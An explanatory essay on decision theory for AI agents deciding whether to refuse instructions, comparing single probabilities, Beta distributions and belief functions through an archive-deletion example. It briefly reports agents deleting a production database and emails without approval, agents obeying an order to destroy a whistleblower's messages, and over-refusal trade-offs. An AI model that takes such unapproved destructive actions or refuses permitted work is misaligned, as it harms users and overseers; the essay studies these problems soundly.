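# How an AI should represent uncertain evidence of harm when deciding whether to refuse an instruction

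## The decision to refuse and three kinds of uncertainty about harm

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks for someone with tools, such as sending emails, editing files, placing orders or changing databases. People instruct agents in ordinary language, and some of what they ask for would do harm, so developers train agents to refuse some instructions. The wording of an instruction often leaves open whether carrying it out would be harmful, so designers have to decide how an agent should represent partial evidence of harm. Statisticians, philosophers and economists debated the general problem long before language models existed. They have proposed representing such evidence with a single probability, a belief function or a set of probabilities, and the choice can change which instructions an agent refuses.

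Harm is one of several grounds for refusal. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) lists five things a robot should check before it accepts an instruction: whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is able to, whether it can do it now, whether its role obliges it to, and whether the act would violate a norm. Uncertainty about harm arises in the last check.

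### An instruction to delete records

Suppose a company has an agent that manages its customer archive, and an employee instructs it to delete all archived records of one customer. The deletion is permanent.

An instruction to delete records may be routine. Under European data protection law, a person can require a company to erase the data it holds on them. This right does not apply where the company needs the data to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim, among other exceptions listed in the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*. The same deletion can also be a crime. In the United States, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly destroyed or tampered with a record and intended to impede, obstruct or influence an actual or contemplated federal investigation, according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction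 *19.4 Obstruction of Justice*. The agent can receive an identical command in both cases, which differ in the employee's purpose and in whether anyone is investigating or likely to.

In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) tested an extreme form of the criminal case. The agent read a fictional bank's staff messages, including a whistleblower's plea for help from the basement, and then an order from the chief executive to delete everything the whistleblower had sent that day. Although there was little doubt about the facts, agents running on 16 different models deleted messages in 105 of 160 runs. The archive example poses a different difficulty, because even an agent built to have good intentions may not know which case it is in.

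The agent can comply, refuse, or ask a question first. The question here is about a fact, such as whether an investigation is open, and the example assumes that the answer is true and settles whether to comply. In *DelegationBench*, a test of when agents should check with their users, Pochampally (2026) distinguishes asking for facts from asking for permission, which an agent may need even when it has every fact.

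Each outcome gets a loss, a number that measures how bad it is:

| Action | Instruction is harmless | Instruction is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0 | 9 |
| Refuse | 1 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.3 | 0.3 |

These figures are assumptions, not measurements. I set the second error at 9 because wrongly refusing an erasure causes a delay and perhaps a complaint, while a wrongful permanent deletion can't be undone. Agents have already caused such losses. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) lists an agent from the coding company Replit that deleted a production database during a code freeze, and another agent, OpenClaw, that purged the emails of a safety director at Meta. The users had not approved either deletion, so neither agent was obeying a harmful order, but both cases show how much damage a single command can do.

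Asking also has drawbacks. It takes up a person's time, and Briggs and colleagues cite preliminary experiments in which a robot that asked for clarification of an improper command, instead of rejecting it outright, risked being a bad influence on bystanders and the person who gave the command. A penalty of 0.3 for asking is low enough to make it worth considering but too high to ask every time.

### Over-refusal and under-refusal

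Over-refusal means refusing an instruction that would have been harmless to carry out, and under-refusal means carrying out a harmful one. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless instructions that the agent refuses, and the under-refusal rate is the share of harmful instructions that it carries out, so the two rates have different denominators.

Neither rate is enough to judge an agent by itself, since an agent that refuses everything has an under-refusal rate of zero. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using two versions of every task, one where the agent should act and one where it should hold back. The agent scores only if it gets both right, so always acting and always refusing both score zero.

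Most methods for deciding when to refuse amount to comparing a score with a threshold. The agent, or a separate component that screens its actions, scores each instruction for apparent harm, and the agent refuses any instruction that scores above the threshold. Harmful instructions score higher on average, but some harmless ones score higher than some harmful ones. Lowering the threshold therefore makes the agent refuse more harmless instructions as well as more harmful ones.

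Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, can be used to quantify this. Suppose each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, and the two averages are two standard deviations apart (a standard deviation is the usual measure of a curve's width). With the bar midway between the averages, both error rates are about 16%. Lowering the bar from the midpoint by half a standard deviation reduces under-refusal to 7% but increases over-refusal to 31%, and raising it by the same amount reverses the two rates. To get both rates down to 7%, the scores would have to separate the groups better, with averages three standard deviations apart.

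Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied this analysis to 13 models. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any request. In all 13 models, prompts that stressed refusing produced a lower bar for refusal than prompts that stressed answering. Prompts had a smaller and less consistent effect on separation. The same trade-off appeared in *RISA* (2026), a method for calibrating refusals that uses an explicit threshold. Raising the threshold could reduce over-refusal slightly, but only by weakening protection against harmful prompts.

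Any richer representation of evidence should therefore do more than make an agent uniformly more cautious, since a designer could get the same result by lowering the threshold for refusal.

### Probability and expected loss

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how likely something is. A frame is a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true, so their probabilities add up to 1. The frame here has two members, harmful and harmless. If the probability of harm is *p*, the probability of harmlessness is 1 − *p*.

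A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. It equals the probability that both are true divided by the probability of the thing given. Suppose a company's log holds 200 past deletion instructions, of which 100 turned out to be harmful. Sixty of the 200 arrived within a month after a letter from an investigator, and 54 of those 60 were harmful. The probability of harm across the whole log is 100/200, or 0.5. The probability of harm given a recent letter is (54/200) ÷ (60/200), or 0.9. Learning that an instruction followed such a letter therefore raises its probability of harm from 0.5 to 0.9.

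The expected loss of an action is the sum of its losses in each possible case, each multiplied by the probability of that case. Complying has an expected loss of 9 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 9*p*. The expected loss is 1 − *p* for refusing and 0.3 for asking, whatever *p* is.

| Probability of harm | Comply | Refuse | Ask first | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.30 | Comply |
| 0.50 | 4.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Ask |
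| 0.90 | 8.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Refuse |

The standard advice is to take the action with the lowest expected loss. All of it depends on having a *p* to put in.

### Three ways to arrive at 50%

An agent can arrive at a *p* of 0.5 from very different evidence. Consider three versions of the archive example.

*Known risk* is the uncertainty that remains when the frequency of harm in similar cases is well established. For example, an agent has a log of 200 similar instructions, half of them harmful, and nothing to distinguish the new instruction from the rest. It gets its 50% probability of harm by counting the harmful cases in the log.

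*Ignorance* is uncertainty from having little or no relevant evidence, as when there is no log, the employee is unknown, and the records are encrypted. The principle of insufficient reason, an old rule of thumb, assigns equal probabilities when there is no reason to favor one possibility over another, so two possibilities get 50% each.

*Conflict* is uncertainty due to substantial evidence on both sides. The company's privacy officer says that the customer asked for erasure and that nobody is investigating. A company lawyer says that the records bear on an investigation already under way. Each has been right about such questions nine times in ten. If harm and harmlessness are equally likely at first and the two people judge independently, the lawyer's statement multiplies the odds of harm by nine and the officer's divides them by nine, so the probability of harm is again 50%.

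A single probability shows which way the evidence leans but not how much evidence there is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) distinguishes the two and explains that evidence can be balanced because there is too little of it or because its parts disagree. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives the example of an expert who puts the probability of a catastrophe at 0.25. The expert may have complete evidence, with a quarter of it for the catastrophe and three quarters against, or the evidence may amount to only 0.001 for and 0.003 against, with everything else unknown. The probability is 0.25 in both cases because the ratio of evidence for and against is the same.

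People do treat these situations differently. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls, one with exactly 50 of each color and the other with an unknown mix. Most people do not care which color they bet on within either urn, but they prefer to bet on the known urn whichever color they are betting on. If people simply bet on the likelier event, no single probabilities fit these choices, because red and black would both have to be more probable in the known urn, yet the two probabilities must add up to 1 in each urn. Ellsberg attributed the difference to the amount, type, reliability and "unanimity" of the information, so both scarce and conflicting evidence count as ambiguous on this account.

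Smithson, Priest and colleagues (2019), in *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes*, tested ambiguity and conflict separately by asking 470 adults to imagine choosing between pairs of art experts. In one set of descriptions, one pair agreed that 10 of 20 works were genuine, another pair was unsure and put the number between 8 and 12, and a third pair disagreed, with one expert counting 8 and the other 12. The midpoint was 10 in each case. Across all the summarized descriptions, participants chose the agreeing pair over the unsure pair 84% of the time and over the disagreeing pair 82% of the time, and they preferred unsure experts to disagreeing ones in 65% of choices. These results are evidence about human preferences in hypothetical choices, and an AI need not share those preferences. Smithson (2015), in *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*, also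 calls it an open question whether ambiguity and conflict are distinct, and notes that the distinction appears unnecessary in some theories that use sets of probabilities.

A more practical reason for an agent to distinguish the three kinds of uncertainty is that they call for different next steps. When the log already shows harm in 100 of 200 cases, one more harmful case only moves the frequency to 101 in 201, so further counting is pointless and only facts about this particular customer will help. Under ignorance, almost any relevant fact is useful. Under conflict, the agent needs to find out which of the two people is mistaken, and why.

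People disagree about whether the kind of uncertainty should also change the action when no further facts are available. If a 2% probability of harm comes from thousands of past cases, complying has an expected loss of 0.18, which is less than the loss from asking. If the 2% is a guess, and 20% would have been just as easy to defend, the expected loss from complying might really be 1.8, six times the loss from asking. Ellsberg wrote out how a defender of single probabilities would answer this worry. The estimate already includes the bad possibilities, weighted by how likely they are, so worrying about them again counts them twice. Ellsberg's imagined decision-maker replies that the estimate rests on very little, and that when the stakes are high it is reasonable to ask how much one might lose. The two sides disagree about whether a best guess made on almost no evidence deserves the same trust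 as a frequency.

### Uncertain facts and disputed harms

The first two kinds of uncertainty are about what will happen if the records are deleted (someone may hold a copy) and what the employee intends. These are questions of fact, which more evidence could in principle resolve. The third is disagreement about what counts as harm. Suppose everyone knows that the customer wants the records erased, that no investigation exists, and that the file contains an old complaint about a dangerous product. One person might still see the erasure as a lawful exercise of privacy while another sees it as harm to future buyers. Learning more about the archive might not settle their disagreement, and averaging their views into a "50% chance of harm" would not measure how often anything happens.

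Cases like this are common enough to show up when people label data. Pochampally gave three annotators the same 156 short scenarios and asked whether an agent should act, ask or refuse. The annotators were unanimous on 79, split two to one on 70, and reached no majority on 7. Some of the disagreement may reflect different guesses about the facts, since harm was only one consideration in choosing a response. Briggs and colleagues note that the norms people apply, and the weight they give each one, vary between cultures.

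In the expected-loss calculation, factual uncertainty belongs in the probabilities and disagreement over values belongs in the losses. Suppose two people agree that *p* is 0.2, but one rates the loss from a wrongful deletion at 9 and the other rates it at 1. By the first person's rating, complying has an expected loss of 1.8, so the agent should ask. By the second's, the expected loss is 0.2, so the agent should delete the records. The three representations below all deal with beliefs and take the definition of harm and the table of losses as given.

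### Three representations

A *single probability* assigns one number to each possibility. A *belief function* assigns weight to sets of possibilities, so weight unsupported by evidence can stay on "harmful or harmless" without being divided between the two. A *set of probabilities*, or credal set, contains every probability assignment consistent with the evidence.

Lohn's example of a half-seen die shows the difference. A fair six-sided die has a star on one face, two blank faces, and three faces that nobody has seen. A single probability of rolling a star, based on the visible faces, is 1/3. A belief function gives two numbers, 1/6 for the evidence that supports a star and 4/6 for what the evidence does not rule out. A credal set contains every probability that the hidden faces could produce, from 1/6 to 4/6.

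## A single probability of harm

An agent that represents its evidence as a single probability of harm, *p*, uses *p* and the table of losses to decide whether to follow an instruction. The table alone determines how high *p* can go before the agent should stop complying, so a designer can work out that threshold before any instruction arrives.

### The refusal threshold

Suppose the archive agent cannot ask questions. Its expected loss is 9*p* if it complies and 1 − *p* if it refuses. These are equal when *p* is 0.1, so the agent should comply when *p* is below 0.1 and refuse when *p* is above it. In general, the threshold is the loss from over-refusal divided by the sum of the losses from over-refusal and under-refusal, here 1 ÷ (1 + 9). If a wrongful deletion were 99 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the threshold would fall to 0.01.

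A low threshold makes some over-refusal unavoidable. If 100 instructions each have a 15% probability of harm, refusing them all blocks about 85 harmless ones, for a total loss of 85, while complying with them all carries out about 15 harmful ones, for a total loss of 135. The agent is therefore right to refuse, even though most of its refusals are mistakes. A designer who finds that many mistaken refusals unacceptable has to revise the losses or give the agent better evidence.

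If the agent can also ask, at a fixed loss of 0.3, complying is better than asking only when 9*p* is below 0.3, so *p* must be below 1/30, or about 3.3%. Refusing is better than asking only when 1 − *p* is below 0.3, so *p* must be above 0.7. The agent should ask everywhere in between. This range is wide because complying and refusing both have an expected loss of 0.9 at the old threshold, three times the loss from asking. If asking also had a loss of 0.9, the range would disappear.

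Statisticians call this kind of problem classification with a reject option, an idea that *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (2025) credits to Chow's 1957 work. "Reject" here means declining to classify, so it corresponds to asking rather than refusing. The best rule, according to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), is to find the answer with the lowest expected loss and decline to give it if that loss exceeds the fixed loss assigned to declining.

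The loss from asking may also depend on whether the instruction is harmful. For example, a question could warn an employee who is destroying evidence and give them time to find another way. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) includes formulas for this situation. If the loss from asking is 0.3 when the instruction is harmless but 1.2 when it is harmful, the agent should still comply when the probability of harm is below about 0.04, but it should refuse above 0.37 instead of 0.7.

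All these thresholds apply to calibrated probabilities, meaning that about one in ten instructions with a *p* of 0.1 are harmful. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) gives an example in which a system that used its raw scores declined to answer too often.

### Bayes' rule and disagreeing monitors

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of harmlessness. A 5% probability of harm means odds of 1 to 19. The rule is:

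odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence if the instruction is harmful, divided by the probability of seeing it if the instruction is harmless.

Suppose that 5% of deletion instructions are harmful, and that the company runs a monitor, a separate program that either flags or clears each instruction. The monitor flags 90% of harmful instructions and 10% of harmless ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 9 and a clearance has a likelihood ratio of 1/9. A second monitor is equally accurate and makes its errors independently of the first.

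| Evidence | Odds of harm | Probability of harm | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 1 to 19 | 5% | Ask |
| One flag | 9 to 19 | 32% | Ask |
| One clearance | 1 to 171 | 0.6% | Comply |
| Two flags | 81 to 19 | 81% | Refuse |
| One flag, one clearance | 1 to 19 | 5% | Ask |

When a monitor that is right 90% of the time flags an instruction once, the instruction is still more likely to be harmless than harmful, because harmless instructions are so common that false alarms outnumber true ones.

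When the monitors disagree, the probability goes back to 5%. The chance that the first flags and the second clears is 0.9 × 0.1 if the instruction is harmful and 0.1 × 0.9 if it is harmless. Because these are equal, the disagreement is no evidence either way. The statistician I. J. Good called the likelihood ratio a "factor" and worked with its logarithm, so that independent pieces of evidence add instead of multiplying. On that scale, a flag and a clearance sum to zero.

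When the evidence for and against harm balances, an agent's probability of harm therefore stays at its starting value, called the prior. The probability was 50% after the lawyer and the privacy officer spoke only because it was 50% before. An agent that treats every disagreement as a 50% chance of harm ignores its base rate. If it could not ask questions, it would refuse instructions that it should carry out, because 5% is below the 10% threshold and 50% is far above it.

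The 81% figure assumes that the two monitors are independent. If the second is a copy of the first, its flag adds no evidence, so the probability of harm stays at 32% and the agent should ask instead of refusing.

### The case for a single probability

The best-known argument for using probabilities at all is that an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that loses money whatever the truth is. In this argument, someone who believes a claim to degree 0.6 regards 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. An agent that believes to degree 0.6 that a deletion is harmful, and also to degree 0.6 that it is harmless, will therefore pay $1.20 for a ticket on each claim. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the agent will lose 20 cents whether or not the deletion is harmful.

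The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the argument to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Anyone whose betting prices break the rules of probability is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees them a loss. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse, that if prices obey the rules, and the bets allowed are suitably limited, neither side can be guaranteed a loss.

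The argument is weak as a warning about losing money, because an agent can decline to bet, and a generous bookmaker could reverse the bets and give it a sure gain. Ramsey's deeper point was about consistency: someone who breaks the rules of probability will choose differently depending on how the options are described. Suppose the archive agent gives harm a probability of 0.12 and harmlessness a probability of 0.95. It will refuse if it checks whether the probability of harm is above 0.1, but comply if it checks whether the probability of harmlessness is above 0.9.

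Critics who favor ranges of probability object to the premise that a degree of belief is a price at which one should be willing either to buy or sell. Someone who knows almost nothing about the archive might pay up to 20 cents for a ticket on harm, sell one for no less than 70 cents, and do neither in between. No bookmaker can guarantee that person a loss. The archive agent can't abstain in the same way, because leaving the records alone amounts to refusing, but having to choose an action does not by itself commit it to a single probability of harm.

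The statistician Leonard Savage argued from preferences instead of bets. He proved in 1954 that a person whose preferences among actions satisfy certain conditions chooses as if minimizing expected loss with a single set of probabilities. One condition is completeness: for any two actions, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Another is the sure-thing principle: if two actions would have the same result in some possible case, that case should not affect the choice between them. For example, a disk failure may already have destroyed the customer's records. Complying and refusing would then have the same result, so the agent should choose as if the disk were intact.

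The philosopher Mark Kaplan rejects completeness, the requirement that an agent rank all its options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguishes being indifferent between two options from being undecided. A small improvement to one option is enough to make an indifferent person prefer it, but may leave an undecided person still undecided. Kaplan objects that demanding a complete ranking, and with it an exact probability for everything, means "not giving evidence its due".

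Ellsberg challenged the sure-thing principle with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black to win $100. But if yellow also wins in both bets, most would rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. Under the principle, adding yellow to both bets should not change which one people prefer. No probabilities fit both choices, because red would have to be both more and less likely than black. Ellsberg found that many careful people stood by these choices after considering the conflict, including Savage when Ellsberg last tested him.

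Researchers disagree about how often people choose this way. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) calls the behavior ubiquitous, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which it was rarer than generally supposed. Surveys of people's preferences can't show that those preferences are reasonable. Better evidence is that Savage and others kept these preferences after reflection, because Savage offered the conditions as rules that people would want to follow once they had thought about them.

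A newer family of arguments, which the philosopher James Joyce developed in the 1990s, appeals to accuracy rather than to bets or preferences. Each belief gets a penalty equal to the square of its distance from the truth, where truth counts as 1 and falsehood as 0. An agent that gives 0.6 to harm and 0.6 to harmlessness gets a total penalty of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whichever is true. An agent that gives 0.5 to each gets 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, so it is closer to the truth in either case. In general, for any set of beliefs that breaks the rules of probability, some set that obeys them is more accurate whatever happens.

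This step of the argument assumes that a state of belief consists of one number per claim, which the score then grades. That premise is disputed. The step shows that if beliefs take this form, the numbers should be probabilities, but it gives no reason to think that each claim should have exactly one number.

None of these arguments determines what the probability should be. An agent that puts the base rate of harm at 5% and an agent that puts it at 0.01% can both be consistent, but they will treat the same flag from the same monitor very differently.

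### The weight of evidence

The most common objection to single probabilities is that they leave out how much evidence they are based on. In *A Treatise on Probability* (Keynes, 1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes called this amount of evidence the weight of an argument. New relevant evidence can raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, but it always adds weight. Keynes compared the probability to the difference between the favorable and unfavorable evidence, and the weight to their sum.

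Keynes's example was a pair of urns like the two that Ellsberg asked people to bet on forty years later. Keynes observed that the probability of drawing a white ball is 1/2 for both urns, but that the argument for this figure has more weight when the mixture of balls is known. The economist Frank Knight described a similar pair in the same period and concluded that someone who did not know the mixture would have to act as if the chances were equal, though Ellsberg's subjects did not act this way.

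Keynes was much less sure that weight should affect decisions. The idea seemed plausible to him, but he found it hard to think of a clear example, and he doubted that the theory mattered much in practice. He saw that when knowledge is slight and can be increased, the best action is often to learn more, but he found no principle for deciding when to stop.

Joyce and others argue that it seems reasonable to prefer betting on a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses to betting on an untested coin. If so, our beliefs about the two coins must differ in some way that matters to action. Savage conceded a version of this in a passage that Ellsberg quotes. He admitted that people feel "sure" of some probabilities and "unsure" of others, and that neither his theory nor any other device he knew of made the distinction less vague.

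### Dividing ignorance equally

Under ignorance, the probability itself may also have no firm basis. The principle of insufficient reason, which Keynes renamed the principle of indifference, splits probability equally among the possibilities, so the result depends on how someone lists them. Keynes considered a book of unknown color. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the probability that the book is red is 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 for black and 1/2 for blue, but three mutually exclusive possibilities cannot each have a probability of 1/2.

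If an agent with no evidence gives every possibility in its frame equal probability, the way a designer divides those possibilities can determine whether it refuses. Suppose an archive agent has no evidence about an instruction. If the frame is *harmful* and *harmless*, the probability of harm is 1/2 and the agent asks. If a cautious designer splits harm into obstruction of justice, sabotage and fraud but leaves *harmless* as a single item, the probability of harm is 3/4 and the agent refuses. If another designer lists one kind of harm beside thirty routine reasons for deleting a file, the probability of harm is 1/31, just low enough for the agent to comply.

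Dividing up a numerical scale instead does not help. Keynes took an example from Johannes von Kries about a substance whose specific volume lies somewhere between 1 and 3. The volume seems as likely to be below 2 as above it. Density is 1 divided by specific volume, so it lies between 1/3 and 1 and seems as likely to be below 2/3 as above it. But a density of 2/3 corresponds to a specific volume of 1.5, not 2.

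An agent's estimate of the probability of harm can depend on how the harm rate is expressed. Suppose an agent knows only that between 1% and 10% of deletion instructions are harmful. If the agent treats every rate in that range as equally likely, the average is 5.5%, and it should ask. But the same range can be expressed as one harmful instruction in every *N*, with *N* between 10 and 100. If the agent treats every value of *N* as equally likely, the average rate is about 2.6%, and it should comply.

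Some Bayesians reply that the choice of how to describe a problem already reflects evidence about it. The philosopher Jon Williamson defends a view like this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The reply is fair for coins and dice, whose symmetry people can inspect, but harder to accept for an archive, where the list of possibilities may reflect only how a designer organized the categories. A more practical reply is that a deployed agent usually has some relevant information. It can start with the base rate from similar companies or tasks, though it must then decide how much to trust that rate.

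### A distribution over the harm rate

Bayesians have a fuller answer to the objection about weight. The agent can treat the long-run rate of harm as unknown and assign probabilities to its possible values. The agent's probability that the next instruction is harmful is then the average of those values, weighted by their probabilities. The result is still one number, but it is calculated from a whole distribution, and very different distributions can have the same average.

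A Beta distribution is the standard way to represent an unknown rate. Beta(*a*, *b*) has an average of *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). Each harmful case adds 1 to *a* and each harmless case adds 1 to *b*, so the two numbers act as counts of past cases. Beta(1, 1) is flat, meaning every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and can represent ignorance. Beta(100, 100) has a narrow peak around 0.5 and can represent the log in which 100 of 200 instructions were harmful.

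The distributions Beta(1, 1) and Beta(100, 100) both have an average of 0.5. After one more harmful case, the first becomes Beta(2, 1), with an average of 0.667, and the second becomes Beta(101, 100), with an average of 0.5025. Philosophers call this resistance to new evidence resilience. A Bayesian agent's full set of beliefs shows it, but a single probability that the next instruction is harmful does not.

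Keynes anticipated part of this reply but warned against equating a narrow distribution with a large amount of evidence. A distribution usually narrows as evidence accumulates, but it can also widen. Suppose an agent starts with Beta(1, 19), which has an average of 5% and a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points. One harmful case turns this into Beta(2, 19), raising the average to 9.5% and the standard deviation to 6.3 points. The agent has more evidence but is less certain of the rate. For Beta distributions, the sum *a* + *b* is a better measure of the weight of evidence, since it goes up by 1 with every case.

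Representing conflict between sources requires a different model, in which the agent is uncertain about the sources themselves. Suppose the lawyer and the privacy officer from the earlier example are each right 90% of the time because they each know the answer 80% of the time and guess otherwise, with half their guesses being right. Harm and harmlessness are equally likely at first. If the two disagree, they cannot both know the answer. The probability of harm stays at 50%, but for each of them, the probability of having guessed rises from 20% to 56%.

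An agent with this model knows to check whether the lawyer was guessing. If it finds that the lawyer has seen a letter from investigators, the probability of harm rises to 100%. If it finds that the lawyer was guessing, the officer's word is the only evidence left, and the probability falls to 10%.

The model also handles the base rate sensibly. If only 5% of instructions were harmful, the same disagreement would leave a 96% probability that the lawyer, who raised the alarm, was guessing.

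So a Bayesian agent can distinguish known risk, ignorance and conflict, but this requires a more detailed model. Someone has to supply both a distribution over rates and a set of assumptions about how sources go wrong.

### One decision and many

A single choice between complying, refusing and asking depends only on the average of the harm rate *r*, not on its spread. If *r* is known, complying has an expected loss of 9*r*. If *r* is unknown, the expected loss is 9 times the average of *r*. Beta(1, 1) and Beta(100, 100) have the same average, so they give the same three expected losses, and the agent asks in both cases.

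For the same reason, resilience cannot justify preferring the fair coin to the unknown coin in a single bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a decision rule could favor resilient probabilities, but that such a rule would depart from standard Bayesian theory as much as using a set of probabilities does.

Many Bayesians accept this result and conclude that Ellsberg's subjects were making a mistake or answering a different question. Al-Najjar and Weinstein take the second view. In ordinary life, a person who offers a bet on an unknown urn may know something about it, so suspicion is reasonable, and a standard Bayesian model can include it.

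Their explanation applies well to agents. An employee who wants to destroy evidence has a reason to encrypt the records first, so the agent's inability to read them may itself be evidence of harm. If harmful instructions were three times as likely as harmless ones to involve encrypted records, encryption would raise the probability of harm from 5% to about 14%. The agent would become more cautious because of what it inferred about the employee, without a separate penalty for ignorance.

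Ellsberg thought that after people had combined every clue and rumor into a final estimate, including guesses about how an experimenter might have rigged an urn, they could still ask how far to trust that estimate. He argued that the answer cannot be another probability, since the estimate should already include any evidence about likelihood. A Bayesian can agree with that and still deny that the answer should change the choice.

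The spread of the distribution matters when losses depend on several instructions together. Suppose the company can recover from one wrongful deletion but not from two. The probability that the next two instructions are both harmful is 1/3 with Beta(1, 1) and about 1/4 with Beta(100, 100). The wider distribution gives a higher probability because a high rate of harm, if there is one, affects both instructions.

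A single probability also matters when the agent can learn before it acts. Good proved in 1967 that an agent that follows Savage's theory never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it decides. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reports that Ramsey had reached the result earlier in an unpublished note, and that the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson had published a forerunner in 1931 in "Why do We Prefer Probabilities Relative to Many Data?"

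An agent that has looked at the evidence can still take the action it would have taken without looking, whatever it finds, which leaves its expected loss unchanged. If some possible finding would make another action better, the agent can switch in that case, which lowers its expected loss.

At a base rate of 5%, a free result from one monitor reduces the archive agent's expected loss from 0.3 to 0.087. Without a monitor, the agent's best action is to ask, with a loss of 0.3. With one, it will see a clearance 86% of the time and comply, with an average loss of 0.052. The other 14% of the time it will see a flag and ask, again with a loss of 0.3. The theorem depends on the evidence being free and on the agent updating by Bayes' rule, and it can fail for agents that use sets of probabilities.

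Two agents can therefore agree on what to do now but disagree about whether to gather more evidence. Suppose one agent's beliefs about the harm rate are Beta(1, 19) and another's are Beta(50, 950). Both put the probability of harm at 5%, and both would ask. The company then offers an audit showing how 20 past instructions turned out. The first agent expects a 49% chance that all 20 were harmless, which would lower its probability of harm to 2.5% and let it comply without asking. The audit cuts its expected loss on the next instruction from 0.30 to about 0.26. Even 20 harmless cases would lower the second agent's probability only to 4.9%, so it would still ask, and the audit would not reduce its expected loss.

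This partly supplies the stopping rule that Keynes could not find. The agent should keep gathering evidence as long as the expected reduction in its losses, over all the instructions it still has to handle, is larger than the loss from gathering the evidence. For the first agent, the audit reduces the expected loss by about 0.04 per instruction, so it may not be worth running for a single deletion but is probably worth running for a thousand.

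But the value of an audit depends on the starting distribution, and under ignorance that distribution has the same weakness as the single number. Beta(1, 1) treats all harm rates as equally likely. Statisticians also use Beta(0.5, 0.5) to represent ignorance, because it gives consistent results when they measure the rate on a different scale. Both distributions have an average of 0.5. The choice between them matters less as cases accumulate, and after 10 harmful cases in 40, both put the probability of harm at about 26%. But after a single harmful case, Beta(1, 1) gives 0.667 and Beta(0.5, 0.5) gives 0.75. Since the threshold for refusing is 0.7, an agent using Beta(1, 1) asks about the next instruction, while an agent using Beta(0.5, 0.5) refuses it.

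## Belief functions

An agent that knows nothing can use a belief function to leave its weight uncommitted until some evidence favors harm or harmlessness, so it does not have to choose a starting distribution.

Arthur Dempster published the mathematics behind belief functions in 1967, and Glenn Shafer developed it into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book, so people often call it Dempster–Shafer theory. *Two theories of probability* notes that it resembles eighteenth-century ideas older than Bayes. *Introduction to belief functions* (Denœux, 2017) reports that the theory's uses in classification, risk analysis and combining information have multiplied since the 1990s.

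### Mass, belief and plausibility

A mass function assigns a weight to each set of possibilities from the frame. No weight is negative, the empty set gets zero, and the weights add up to 1. For the archive agent, the other sets are {harmful}, {harmless} and the whole frame, {harmful, harmless}. Weight on the whole frame is uncommitted, because it favors neither possibility.

The agent can then calculate two numbers for any claim. *Belief* is the total mass on sets that imply the claim. *Plausibility* is the total mass on sets compatible with it, which equals 1 minus the belief in the claim's negation.

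In Lohn's die example, the masses are 1/6 on a star, 2/6 on a blank and, for the hidden faces, 3/6 on "star or blank". The belief in a star is 1/6, since only the first mass implies a star. Its plausibility is 4/6, which adds the mass on "star or blank". Belief in a star and belief in a blank add up to only 1/2 because the remaining mass is on the hidden faces.

To represent total ignorance, an AI assigns all the mass to the whole frame. Harm and harmlessness then each have a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. If the AI instead has a log in which 100 of 200 instructions were harmful, it assigns 0.5 to each possibility and nothing to the frame, so belief and plausibility are both 0.5. A single probability would be 50% in both cases, but the mass functions differ.

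Under this representation, the way a designer lists the possibilities also doesn't change an ignorant agent's belief in harm. If the designer splits harm into obstruction, sabotage and fraud, an agent with no evidence still has a belief in harm of 0 and a plausibility of 1. Evidence can also support several possibilities as a group. An agent that finds a forged approval might assign 0.6 to "sabotage or fraud" without dividing it between them.

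A witness who may be unreliable illustrates where masses come from. Lohn imagines that Mrs. Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her testimony gives a belief of 0.8 in his guilt. The other 0.2 is the chance that her testimony has no value either way, so it is not evidence of innocence. Shafer, in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992), treats such a witness as a standard case for comparison with other evidence. By the same reasoning, a flag from a monitor that works 80% of the time assigns a mass of 0.8 to "harmful" and 0.2 to the whole frame.

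An agent can also discount a source that it only partly trusts. If an expert gives a 20% probability of harm and the agent rates the expert as 30% reliable, the agent multiplies the expert's probabilities of harm and no harm by 0.3. It then assigns 0.06 to harmful, 0.24 to harmless and the uncommitted 0.7 to the frame. Belief in harm is only 0.06, but its plausibility is 0.76.

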